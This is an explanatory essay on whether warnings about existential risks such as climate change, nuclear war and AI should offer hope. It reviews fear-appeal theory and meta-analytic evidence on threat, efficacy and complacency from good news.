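# Fear, hope and reassurance in public messages about existential risk

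## What the dispute is about and how it is tested

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree on whether climate change meets this definition, but campaigners describe it as a matter of survival, and most experiments on how to warn people about catastrophes are about climate change. The longest historical record concerns nuclear weapons. Since 2023, a few researchers have also tested messages about AI.

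People who warn the public about existential risk disagree about whether to offer hope. Some believe that alarm without hope paralyses an audience, while others believe that hope lets an audience relax.

### Panic and paralysis

Greta Thunberg, a Swedish climate activist who was then 16, argued against hope in her *Address at World Economic Forum* (2019) in Davos. She said that adults keep telling young people they owe them hope, and she answered, "I don't want you to be hopeful. I want you to panic." She wanted her listeners to feel the fear she felt every day, and then to act.

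Many climate scientists and communicators think this is bad advice. Harvard Gazette's *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024) quotes Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who objects to "doomism" partly because "it potentially leads us down a path of inaction". Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, made a similar complaint about headlines in an interview for the United Nations Environment Programme, *Climate crisis or climate progress?* (2026). She argued that bad news spreads fast but can leave people "paralysed and helpless". Her example was Canada after its wildfire seasons, where people watched smoke cover the country, wondered what they were supposed to do about it, and disengaged.

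These statements make several different complaints, though they all sound like flat contradictions of Thunberg. One complaint is about telling people that it is too late. Writing in The Washington Post, Mann, Hassol and Toles (2017) described doomism as commentary that treats climate change as a lost cause. Their clearest example was the ecologist Guy McPherson, who insisted that humans would probably be extinct within ten years. Hayhoe's complaint is about bad news presented on its own. Mann and colleagues went further than either complaint when they added that "fear does not motivate" and tends to make people disengage, which is a claim about fear itself, whatever else the message contains.

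Thunberg's speech conflicts only with the claim about fear. She told Davos that "we can still fix this" by stopping greenhouse gas emissions. A few months later, in her *Speech at the European Parliament* (2019), she agreed that panicking is a terrible idea unless one has to, and argued that a burning house is such a case. So one can consistently agree with Mann that "too late" paralyses people and with Thunberg that fear moves them. Writers blur this distinction by using "doom" for both kinds of message. Mann and colleagues applied the word to McPherson's prediction and, in a "more nuanced" form, to a magazine article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells on how bad unchecked warming could get.

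Hopeful messages have also drawn criticism. When Thunberg returned to Davos in January 2020, she said that calling for panic did not mean telling people to rely on technologies that do not yet exist at scale. In *To scare or not to scare?*, the psychologist Maskell (2022) described a more general worry that optimistic messages make people feel good, and that people who feel good may become complacent about the sacrifices and political choices the problem requires. From the other side, Mann and Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, complained that their critics dismiss any claim that it is not too late as "hopium", hope sold like a drug. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the hopeful message contains.

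### The parts of a warning

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to move people to a recommended action. The communication researcher Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, divides it into two parts. The threat part covers severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach the audience). Radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer, shows why both matter. In 1988 the US authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but the response was minimal. According to Witte, people underestimated how serious the gas was and thought their own homes had less of it than average.

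The other part of a fear appeal concerns efficacy. This includes response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy, the belief that one is able to carry it out. In Witte's example of skin cancer, a person needs to think both that sunscreen works and that she can manage to put it on. Witte's theory, the extended parallel process model, predicts that people who feel threatened but see no workable response will try to control their fear instead of the danger.

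No personal precaution protects against nuclear war the way sunscreen protects against sunburn. For dangers of that size, the third kind of efficacy matters a great deal. This is collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can reduce the danger. The psychologist Albert Bandura explained in *Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy* that he introduced the idea because people can achieve many of the outcomes they want only by working together. A voter may know how to write to a legislator and doubt that her letter would change anything, but still believe that a hundred thousand letters would.

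Researchers do not use the terms "self-efficacy" and "response efficacy" consistently. Bostrom, Hayes and Crosman (2019), in *Efficacy, Action, and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks*, complained that measures of efficacy vary so much that it is hard to compare studies. Sometimes only the label differs: Bandura called response efficacy "outcome expectancy", as *What motivates people to defend science* points out. In other cases, a question labelled as one kind of efficacy measures another. *Tipping points ahead?*, an experiment on climate predictions, measured self-efficacy by asking people whether their individual actions "will contribute to a solution of the climate crisis". By Witte's definitions that question is mostly about response efficacy, because a person could be certain of her ability to give up flying and still answer no. *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence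 in managing the climate crisis?* separates the two senses, using one name for confidence in performing an action and another for confidence in reaching a goal. Many papers do not, so it helps to check how a question was worded before relying on its label.

Reassurance is a statement that the danger is smaller than it seemed, is shrinking, or is being handled by someone else. A hope message is a statement that a good outcome is possible and that some action would make it more likely. In an example of reassurance that Witte quotes, European authorities told their citizens after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident that their own countries' reactors were safe. This addressed the threat, but many people wanted to know about efficacy. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if an accident happened, while 11% wanted information about the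 risk of one.

### One warning, five endings

Here is an invented warning of the kind that experimenters use:

> The climate is changing faster than at any time in human history. Seas are rising, droughts last longer and storms hit harder. Your town will not escape. A child born there this week will grow up with summers that local hospitals cannot cope with.

The passage contains severity and susceptibility and nothing else. The table gives five ways to finish it, also invented.

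| Ending | Last lines | What a reader who believes them may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | The passage stops there. | The danger is grave. |
| Report of progress | "But clean energy is growing fast, and forecasts of warming are lower than they were." | The danger is shrinking. |
| Rescue | "But engineers are building machines that will take the carbon back out of the air." | Someone else is dealing with it. |
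| Action that would work | "Closing the country's coal plants would cut its emissions by a third. Parliament votes in May. Letters from voters carried the last such vote, and yours takes ten minutes." | The danger is grave, and we can reduce it. |
| Too late | "Nothing that anyone does now can prevent this." | The danger is grave, and effort is pointless. |

The report of progress and the rescue are both reassurance messages. They make the threat look smaller, or make dealing with it look like somebody else's job, and they give the reader nothing to do. The action ending is a hope message. It leaves the threat as large as before and adds all three kinds of efficacy: closing the plants would cut emissions, voters together have won such a vote, and writing a letter takes ten minutes. "Too late", the fatalistic ending, also leaves the threat as large but denies that any response would work.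 When the passage stops after the warning, readers have to judge for themselves what is possible. Witte expects them to draw on past experience and prior beliefs, so the same warning can leave two people in different states of mind.

In everyday talk, the report of progress, the rescue and the action would all count as "a hopeful ending", and real messages usually mix them. For example, the last paragraph of the article by Mann and colleagues lists the commitments of cities, companies and nearly every government, mentions the rapid movement of energy markets towards cleaner sources, and says there is still time to avoid the worst if we act boldly now. It combines some progress, some help from others and from technology, and a call to action that names no particular action. If such a paragraph moved readers, or failed to, nobody could tell which of these elements was responsible.

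The same piece of good news can also offer either reassurance or hope, depending on whether the message connects it to something people did and could do again. Hayhoe told UNEP that action to date has lowered projected warming this century by more than a degree. Taken alone, this is reassuring, but she used it as evidence of efficacy, asking why people who had done that much could not do more.

Other proposals for countering despair can be divided in the same way. The article *I have no future* (2025) suggests, among other replies to doomism, that it misunderstands the science, that limiting warming can still save a great deal, and that people underestimate how many others support climate action. The first reply may reduce the perceived threat, the second conveys response efficacy, and the third bears on collective efficacy.

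Hope is hard to separate from reassurance, even in questionnaires designed to distinguish constructive hope from false hope. The journalist Katarina Zimmer, in Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism*, describes a survey that counted agreement with "humanity will rise to the occasion" as constructive hope, and agreement that nature will take care of warming as false hope. The second statement is reassurance, but the first could mean either "we will do this" or "they will", and a person who means "they" may see no reason to act. The environmental psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh told Undark that many people accept that the problem is serious, have heard from politicians that technology will solve it, and see little for themselves to do.

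Maskell adopts a definition of the feeling of hope as yearning for a better outcome when the odds are not good. A reader might feel this after any of the three pleasant endings, so ratings of how hopeful people feel will not show which kind of message they received.

### What researchers measure

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a message, then ask everyone the same questions. Some researchers keep the alarming passage the same and change only its last lines. The conclusions they can draw depend heavily on which questions they ask.

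The weakest measure of a message's effect is how afraid or hopeful readers feel, because the same feeling is compatible with almost any behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore for the point that knowing people have become afraid is not enough to predict whether they will sell their shares, listen to the weather report or run.

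Risk perception, a judgement of how great the danger is, comes next. It is closer to the purpose of a warning, but a person can give a danger the highest rating and still do nothing about it. Beliefs about efficacy belong at about the same level.

Studies also measure stated intentions, such as whether people would sign a petition, contact an official or join a rally. These at least concern action, but stating an intention takes no effort, and people may intend to take less effective actions. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* notes that people favour low-impact actions like recycling over high-impact ones like flying less.

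Support for a policy, such as a limit on carbon emissions, usually ranks a little higher as an outcome when only governments can control the danger, since public support is much of what a campaign is trying to produce. This ranking is debatable. Supporting a policy is an attitude, and *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review, treats attitudes as "upstream" of intentions and behaviour. That makes sense for vaccination, where the person who forms the intention also gets the injection, but no one can carry out an arms treaty alone.

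Observed behaviour is the strongest outcome measure, but it is also the rarest. Only one of the 54 articles in the vaccination review used it. *Tipping points ahead?* shows how a survey can measure behaviour. Participants could enter a lottery for a €50 voucher and decide beforehand how much of it, from €0 to €50, would go to an environmental organisation if they won. The decision involves real money, but the expected cost is small. If the chance of winning were one in a hundred, a €20 pledge would cost 20 cents on average.

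### Reading the numbers

Suppose 400 people read the warning above, and half of them, chosen at random, also read the report of progress at the end. Everyone then rates how likely they are to write to a legislator, from 1 to 7. The average is 4.3 for those who read only the warning and 4.0 for those who also read the report. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their group's average, is 1.5.

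The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. A d of 0.5 raises this to 64. Small effects are also hard to measure precisely. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on d is about 0.2 either way, so the true effect here could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4.

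Now suppose the experimenters also measured fear and found that the ending lowered it by one point. Among people who read the same version, each extra point of fear went with 0.4 points more willingness to write. The indirect effect, the part of the ending's effect that is statistically attributed to the change in fear, is therefore −1 × 0.4 = −0.4. The total effect was only −0.3, so the remaining +0.1 must have come from something else. Perhaps the good news persuaded a few readers that action works.

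If the effect through that other route had been +0.4, it would have cancelled the indirect effect of −0.4. Both groups would have had the same average willingness, so d would have been zero. A paper can therefore correctly report an indirect effect on willingness even when the ending made no difference to average willingness.

A second reason for caution is that the experiment randomized who read the ending, but not who felt afraid. People who already cared about the climate may both frighten more easily and be more willing to write letters. If so, the figure of 0.4 partly reflects their existing concern, and making someone else one point more afraid would have a smaller effect.

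## How an alarming message leads to action or to avoidance

The idea that too much fear backfires goes back to a 1953 study in which the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American school students talks on dental hygiene that differed in how frightening they were. The most frightening talk changed the students' habits least. The review *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that Janis and Feshbach described several ways anxious people defend themselves against a message. Some stop paying attention, some become hostile to the speaker and reject his arguments, and others forget what they heard, lose interest or decide that the danger is not so serious.

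Researchers explained such results by treating fear as a drive, somewhat like hunger. A frightening message creates an unpleasant tension, and people do whatever relieves it. If promising to brush properly is enough to calm them, they will accept the advice. If they are too frightened for that to work, they will avoid the subject instead. Persuasion should therefore rise with fear up to a moderate level and then fall, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

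Most researchers gave up this theory in the 1970s. Allen and Witte (2004) gave two reasons in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a shortened French version of their 2000 review. Too few experiments had produced the upside-down U, and researchers had failed to confirm the theory's central assumption, that people accept a message because their fear goes down.

The upside-down U is hard to test, because one team's "moderate" fear may be another team's "low". To deal with this problem, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones), used only experiments that compared at least three levels of fear, and found 21 such samples. The most frightening version and the middle version did about equally well (d = −0.05). They concluded that extra fear stops helping at some point but does no harm. That is a little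 too confident, because the margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so very frightening messages could still be somewhat worse than moderate ones, or somewhat better.

Janis and Feshbach may also have chosen a subject, dental hygiene, on which fear appeals work poorly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had almost no effect on average in 14 samples on dental hygiene (d = 0.06), compared with 0.40 for disease prevention, but the results varied too much to show that the subject caused the difference.

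Most experiments compare people who saw a frightening message with other people who saw a milder one. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) describes newer research that compares the same person at different levels of fear, and there the upside-down U curve does appear. The two findings are compatible, because each person may be easiest to persuade at a particular level of fear even if the more frightening message persuades more people on average.

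### Controlling the danger and controlling the fear

In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal suggested that a warning sets off two separate processes: danger control, in which people try to deal with the threat, and fear control, in which they try to deal with how they feel about it. A woman who finds a lump in her breast can see a doctor, or she can refuse to think about it, which may make her feel better sooner but leaves the lump unexamined.

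Leventhal's distinction changed how researchers thought about warnings, but as Allen and Witte point out, he never specified what leads a person to action rather than avoidance. Ronald Rogers came closer with his protection motivation theory, which he proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. Rogers identified four beliefs that lead people to accept a warning: that the threat is severe, that they are susceptible to it, that the recommended response works (response efficacy), and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Fear has only a small role in his theory, accompanying the perception of severity.

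Rogers expected these beliefs to strengthen each other's effects. For example, knowing that a vaccine works should matter more to someone who thinks the disease is dangerous. He could not confirm the full pattern in experiments, though researchers who tested his theory usually found that at least one belief about the threat interacted with at least one belief about efficacy. Allen and Witte object that the theory explains why warnings succeed but does little to explain how they fail.

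In the extended parallel process model, published in 1992, Witte used the beliefs Rogers had described to answer Leventhal's question. A person who meets a warning judges the threat first. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect her, she ignores the message without considering whether the advice would work. If it seems serious and likely to affect her, she becomes afraid, and her fear makes her want to act. She considers efficacy only after this.

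If a frightened reader thinks the recommended action works and that she can manage it, she starts to think about how to reduce the danger, and usually follows the advice. If she doubts either, she will see no point in trying to control the danger and will try to reduce her fear instead. She may deny the risk ("I won't get skin cancer"), avoid the subject because it is too frightening, or ignore the message because she thinks it is meant to manipulate her. Witte calls this last response reactance. The avoidance in Witte's model resembles what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called "psychic numbing", in which people shut off their feelings about nuclear war.

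In this model, threat determines how motivated people are to respond, and efficacy determines whether they act or avoid the issue. A frightened person who turns off the news may be as motivated as one who joins a campaign.

### Witte's rule for two readers

Witte also gave communicators a rule for predicting how an audience will respond, which is to subtract perceived threat from perceived efficacy. People are expected to try to control the danger if the result is positive, and to try to control their fear if it is negative.

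Suppose Maria and Tom both read the warning about rising seas and longer droughts, with the ending that asks them to write to parliament about closing the coal plants. They then rate four beliefs from 1 to 5.

| Belief | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The harm would be severe | 5 | 5 |
| It is likely to reach me | 4 | 4 |
| Letters to parliament would help | 5 | 2 |
| I am able to write one | 5 | 5 |
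| Efficacy minus threat | 10 − 9 = +1 | 7 − 9 = −2 |

Maria and Tom agree about the danger of climate change, and both can write a letter to a politician. The only difference is that Tom thinks politicians throw letters away. The rule predicts that Maria will write, while Tom will stop reading about the climate or persuade himself that the activists exaggerate.

A message could give Tom the same score as Maria in two ways. It could convince him that letters won the last such vote. If his rating for letters rises from 2 to 5, his score becomes 10 − 9 = +1. Or it could reassure him that his own town is fairly safe. If his rating for the likelihood of harm falls from 4 to 1, his score becomes 7 − 6 = +1.

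Witte's theory predicts different behaviour in these two cases, even though the scores are equal. Once Tom feels safe, he has less reason to respond at all. A third reader who rated both threat questions 1 and both efficacy questions 5 would score +8, far above Maria, and would probably do nothing. So the rule is useful only for people who already feel threatened, and a communicator who looked only at the score could think a message had worked when it had only reassured people.

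The arithmetic is also cruder than the theory. It assumes that one point of threat is worth one point of efficacy, and there is no particular reason to believe this. An extra point of threat also always lowers the score by one, whether efficacy is high or low. But Allen and Witte describe the relation between threat and efficacy as multiplicative, so the effect of each depends on the level of the other. More threat should help when people believe they can do something about it, and should do little good, or even harm, when they do not. Statisticians call this an interaction, and researchers should find one if Witte is right.

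### What the pooled experiments found

Witte and Mike Allen looked for this interaction in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which drew on more than a hundred articles. Stronger fear appeals were more persuasive than weaker ones, with correlations of 0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour (d of about 0.2 to 0.3). Stronger appeals also produced more denial, avoidance and reactance, with a correlation of 0.20 (d of about 0.4). People who reacted defensively were less likely to follow the advice.

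This supports Leventhal's basic idea. A frightening message can increase both action and avoidance in the same audience, so both sides of the argument about fear can find people who respond as they describe.

Allen and Witte found that threat and efficacy each made messages more persuasive, but they found no significant sign that the effect of one depended on the other. Even when efficacy was low, high-threat messages did better than low-threat ones, which they had not expected from Witte's model. They suggested that a serious threat makes people pay attention whatever else the message contains, and that they may have had too few studies to detect an interaction. Both are possible, but the results fit at least as well with Stephen Sutton's simpler theory, in which the effects of threat and efficacy add up without depending on each other.

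In Allen and Witte's comparison, frightening messages with weak efficacy still persuaded people more than mild ones did. It is therefore odd that they advised health workers that strong fear appeals work only when accompanied by an equally strong efficacy message. Their finding about defensive reactions supports the advice better, since weaker efficacy messages went with more of these reactions (r = −0.11).

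Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought that poor methods had caused the confusion. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did afterwards. Only six studies qualified, but they showed the interaction clearly. Threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. Efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71).

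These few studies are the best-designed tests of Witte's theory. The finding about efficacy under high threat deserves more attention because, if it holds, telling people how to solve a problem does little unless they also think they have one.

Tannenbaum and colleagues instead included as many experiments as they could. They collected 127 articles with 248 samples and 27,372 people, and combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one measure of success. Compared with a milder message or no message, fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.29, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. The average was 0.43 in the 92 samples where the message included an efficacy statement and 0.21 in the 154 samples where it did not.

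Fear appeals worked about twice as well with an efficacy statement, but they also worked without one. The comparison is less secure than it looks because it is mostly between different experiments. Researchers who included efficacy statements may also have recommended easier actions or written better messages.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also did not show that fear was responsible for the messages' effects. Only 71 of their samples included a measure of fear. In those samples the messages raised fear a great deal (d = 1.00), but they may also have caused anger or disgust. Messages can also frighten people without clearly changing what they do. According to *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, threatening messages about driving made people much more afraid, with a correlation of 0.64. But when Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 27 samples on driving safety, the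 average effect was only 0.11, and they could not distinguish it from zero.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped statements about response efficacy and self-efficacy together. Bigsby and Albarracín separated them. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counting only effects on intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The average effect of a fear appeal was d = 0.31, almost the same as the earlier average. This adds little independent confirmation, because all but 15 of the comparisons came from Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, and Dolores Albarracín worked on both projects.

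The new result was that messages explaining that the recommended action works (response efficacy) had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not. Information about people's ability to take the action (self-efficacy) made no such difference; the averages were 0.29 with it and 0.31 without it. This goes against Rogers and Witte, who thought people needed to hear both that the action works and that they can do it.

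Bigsby and Albarracín then checked this against a smaller group of experiments that had varied both the threat and the efficacy information. Among people who saw the more frightening messages, they compared those who also read encouraging efficacy information with those who did not (19 comparisons, 2,166 people). Adding information about response efficacy alone raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73. Adding both kinds raised them by 0.81, but the difference between the two effects is not reliable. These effects are much larger than those in the main analysis, perhaps partly because some comparison groups read that the action was difficult or ineffective, which would widen the gap.

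Self-efficacy may still matter, since only one of the papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used varied self-efficacy information separately from response efficacy information. Many of the recommended actions were also things that people already knew how to do. Telling a student that she can use sunscreen will not change much if she never doubted it. It is safer to conclude that researchers have good evidence for telling people that an action works, but hardly any about the effect of telling them only that they can do it.

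### Does fear without efficacy backfire?

Everyone in this debate expects a frightening message to work better when people believe they can act. They disagree about whether the message still helps a little when people don't believe this, or makes them less willing to act than if they had never seen it.

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) strongly criticised the popularity of fear appeals, arguing that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances" and that people with low efficacy react defensively. Their main example was smoking. In his reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff summarised their argument that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work on people who lack confidence in their ability to change, and that smokers lack confidence in their ability to quit.

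Seven replies followed, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Niederdeppe and Kemp called theirs *Ignoring theory and evidence* (2018), a charge similar to the one Kok and colleagues had made against others. *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (White and Albarracín, 2018) maintained that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. The dispute is partly between researchers who had worked on different meta-analyses. Kok, Peters and Robert Ruiter wrote the analysis of six studies, and Albarracín worked on the analysis of 248 samples. Organisations disagree too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American drug-prevention group, considers them ineffective.

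The large meta-analyses are evidence that frightening messages don't generally backfire. In the 154 samples where the message had no efficacy statement, the average effect was 0.21. It would have been negative if fear without efficacy made things worse. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for backfiring under many other conditions and found no statistically reliable case. The lowest average they report for any of these conditions is −0.11 (margin of error −0.41 to 0.18), from 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that made them feel good about themselves, such as tanning.

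Smoking also supports Kok and colleagues' argument less than it seems to. In 29 comparisons on tobacco, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.27 on intentions and behaviour. Warnings seem to influence smokers even if they doubt that they can quit, though perhaps more in their intention to quit than in actually quitting.

A more direct test is to tell people that the recommended action does not work very well. In one experiment on HIV, participants read that a person can become infected even while using a condom. Across 17 comparisons in which a fear appeal included a statement like this, Bigsby and Albarracín found that the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. When people were told instead that the action would be difficult for them, the average was 0.09, which could not be distinguished from zero, but there were only ten such comparisons, with 575 people.

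I would not give these positive averages much weight because, as Bigsby and Albarracín acknowledge, researchers may have made their frightening messages more persuasive in other ways. Telling people that a condom sometimes fails is also very different from telling them that nothing can save them.

A better defence of Kok and colleagues' claim is that it concerns what people believe, while the large meta-analyses classify messages by what they contain. A message about flossing may have no efficacy statement, but most readers already believe that flossing works and that they can do it. The average of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements therefore comes partly from people who never felt helpless, so it cannot show what fear does to people who do.

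The setting of the experiments may also make frightening messages look more effective than they would be in public. Allen and Witte note that most participants had no choice but to take in the message, and that nobody knows whether ordinary television viewers watch a frightening advertisement or change the channel. Changing the channel is the kind of avoidance that Witte's model predicts, and experimenters prevent some of it by keeping people in their seats.

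Current evidence suggests that a frightening message without an efficacy statement is usually less effective than one that includes it, but does not usually backfire. It could still backfire among people who are convinced that nothing works, and an average across mostly confident people would not show this.

### From personal precautions to political action

That gap matters for existential risk, because most of these experiments concern things people can do for their own health. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, 202 were about health. Only 13 were about the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín, who did not count changes in attitude, found an average effect of 0.06 in 11 comparisons on the environment, compared with 0.55 for cancer.

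Eleven comparisons are too few to establish that fear appeals fail on environmental subjects, but they might plausibly be weaker there because a letter about coal plants, unlike sunscreen, achieves nothing unless many other people write too. Tom's doubts about letters are therefore much more reasonable than doubts about sunscreen would be, and campaigners should expect many people to share them. Neither of the two large meta-analyses had a category for collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together, which would matter most to him.

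Some other results are more encouraging for political campaigns. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action (d = 0.43) than one people must keep up (d = 0.21). Voting for a treaty's supporters or writing a letter before a debate is closer to getting vaccinated than to quitting smoking. The self-efficacy result may also matter less in politics, since most people can sign a petition and their doubts are about whether it would achieve anything.

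Campaigners should be more careful about relying on severity. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing how bad a harm would be, but not how likely it was to reach the audience, affected attitudes and intentions without reliably affecting behaviour. Messages that stressed both did change behaviour. If the pattern carries over to human extinction, which everyone can see would be bad, a message that describes it at length without explaining why the reader should expect it may change opinions more than behaviour.

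These results also bear on the argument about hope, because in Rogers's and Witte's theories the solution is part of what makes a warning work. People often think of it as something a speaker adds to make the facts easier to take. Tom may feel less desperate once he learns that letters won the last vote, without changing his estimate of what will happen if nobody acts.

A speaker can therefore be as alarming as Thunberg and still give people a response they believe in. The experiments support telling people that a particular action reduces the danger, and not just any cheerful sentence will have the same effect. For a political action, the speaker would need to find out what letters, votes or protests have achieved before.

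## How good news can lower the will to act

If fear helps move people to act, calming them may make them less willing to do so. Suppose Maria, who was ready to write to parliament about the coal plants, reads that clean energy is growing fast and that scientists have lowered their forecasts of warming. She decides that the danger is smaller than she thought and feels less distressed. Her distress was part of the reason she wanted to write, so the letter now seems less urgent to her, even though she believes as firmly as before that letters to parliament work.

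Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, used the term "complacency model" for the idea that good news can lower the will to act. They contrasted it with a "motivational model", in which good news makes people feel more capable of dealing with climate change and so more willing to try. The same news could have both effects on one reader, and the result would depend on which was larger.

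The path from good news to complacency can fail at any step. Maria might not believe the forecasts, or she might believe them and stay just as worried. She might also feel calmer and write anyway, because she promised a friend she would. A good test therefore has to measure perceived danger and distress as well as willingness to act.

### The year emissions stopped growing

Hornsey and Fielding drew on a real piece of good news. In 2014, for the first time in 40 years, global carbon emissions did not grow.

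In their first study, with 574 participants, negative emotions were strongly related to motivation to do something about climate change, while hopeful emotions were much more weakly related to it. Negative emotions also went with stronger feelings of efficacy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distress usually makes people feel helpless. But these are correlations, and people who already care about the climate may score higher on negative emotions, motivation and efficacy.

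An earlier experiment, from 2015, suggests that a frightening message can raise efficacy. According to *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* (2021), Hornsey and other colleagues gave people either a high-threat or a low-threat message about the climate. The high-threat group had more collective efficacy afterwards, but no more confidence in what they could do individually. Hornsey's explanation was that people who feel threatened want to feel in control, so they come to believe they have more of it. If he is right, reassuring people could weaken their sense of efficacy along with their fear.

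In the main experiment of 2016, 431 participants read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress on emissions. The optimistic and pessimistic messages both accurately described the same emissions data. The optimistic one emphasised that emissions had been flat for the first time in 40 years, while the pessimistic one said that in 2014 "there was again no reduction in emission levels".

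People who read the optimistic message thought climate change was less of a risk to them, felt less distressed and were less motivated to do anything about it than people who read the pessimistic message. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more capable, although the motivational model predicts that it should.

All of these differences are between readers of the optimistic message and readers of the pessimistic one. The good news might have lowered motivation below that of the neutral readers, or the bad news might have raised it while the good news had no effect. In their subtitle, Hornsey and Fielding say that focusing on progress "weakens" motivation, which describes only the first possibility. Their summary of the results does not compare the optimistic message with the neutral one, so it supports only the narrower claim that a communicator who can truthfully describe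 a figure either way may motivate people more with the gloomier description.

Their measure of motivation, which the 2021 study borrowed, also makes the result look more dramatic than it is. It asks people how far a message made them feel "energised to do more" and feel "a sense of urgency". Someone who has just read that emissions have levelled off can reasonably feel less urgency without dropping any plan to act. In *Good news about good news*, Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024) also object that participants asked how a message affected them can guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly.

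### What later experiments found

Chiancone and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by hiding their good news in a quiz. In May 2023 they asked 2,001 Americans ten factual questions about climate change. Three of the questions had encouraging answers: the cost of building large solar plants had fallen by about 80% in ten years, US carbon emissions had fallen by about 15% since 2007, and solar and wind power employed four times as many Americans as coal. Most people's guesses were too pessimistic. For example, 92% underestimated how far the cost of solar had fallen.

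The researchers then randomly assigned each person to see one of the three answers or none. Afterwards they asked everyone about worry, efficacy, willingness to pay higher taxes and support for stronger climate policy. Participants also decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give to a climate advocacy group if they won.

On average, good news had no detectable effect on any of these. The experiment was large enough that a substantial effect in either direction would probably have shown up. The most worrying result was that the third of participants who had been gloomiest in the quiz pledged about $3.42 less for each encouraging fact they saw. But Chiancone and colleagues had tested many groups and outcomes, so at least one apparent effect was likely to arise by chance, and this result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for that.

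Chiancone and colleagues concluded that governments and campaigners should not hold back success stories for fear of discouraging people. But the facts also failed to make participants more confident that the world would cut its emissions enough. Complacency would start with people deciding that the danger is shrinking, and these participants apparently did not decide that. The researchers recognised this and left open what would happen if people became more optimistic. It is still useful for campaigners to know that three surprising and true pieces of good news were not enough to make people more optimistic, at least in a sample that was half Democrats and only 17% Republicans.

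A German experiment provides a better comparison with neutral information. *The effect of climate news on climate policy support* (Damania, 2024) sets out a registered plan to survey 8,000 adults in eight equal groups. Six groups would read good or bad news about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, whether climate policies work, or whether the world can still meet its temperature targets. A seventh would read neutral climate information, and the eighth would read nothing. Participants would then say which policies they supported and decide how much of a possible €10 prize to give to WWF, a conservation charity.

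The researchers expected bad news to strengthen support for ambitious policy and good news to weaken it. The apparent results support only half of that. Where bad news had a clear effect, it tended to raise support, but good news did not produce a matching drop. Good news that carbon pricing had worked even raised support for carbon pricing. Worry and guilt were associated with more support and calm with less, as the complacency model would predict. This pattern also suggests another reading of Hornsey and Fielding's result, in which their pessimistic message accounted for most of the effect.

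Messages about what people can do might also reassure them. In *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment*, 161 adults in the UK watched a video about the dangers of climate change. Two of the three experimental groups then watched a second video about solutions, which told stories of either individuals or groups of people who had changed how they travelled, eaten less meat or become politically active. Both solution videos strengthened participants' belief that such actions reduce the danger (d ≈ 0.46), but neither made them more committed to acting.

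To explain this, the researchers suggested that the videos had two opposite effects. They increased commitment by strengthening response efficacy, but also decreased it in some other way, perhaps by making the problem seem solvable and therefore less urgent. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure perceived danger or distress after the solution videos.

The statistics give little support to the idea that good news lowers the will to act. Environmentally minded people probably both believe in solutions and are more committed to begin with, which would inflate the indirect effect. Because the total effect was close to zero, that inflation alone could make the remaining direct effect negative. The sample was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. It is safer to conclude that the videos changed people's beliefs without clearly changing their intentions.

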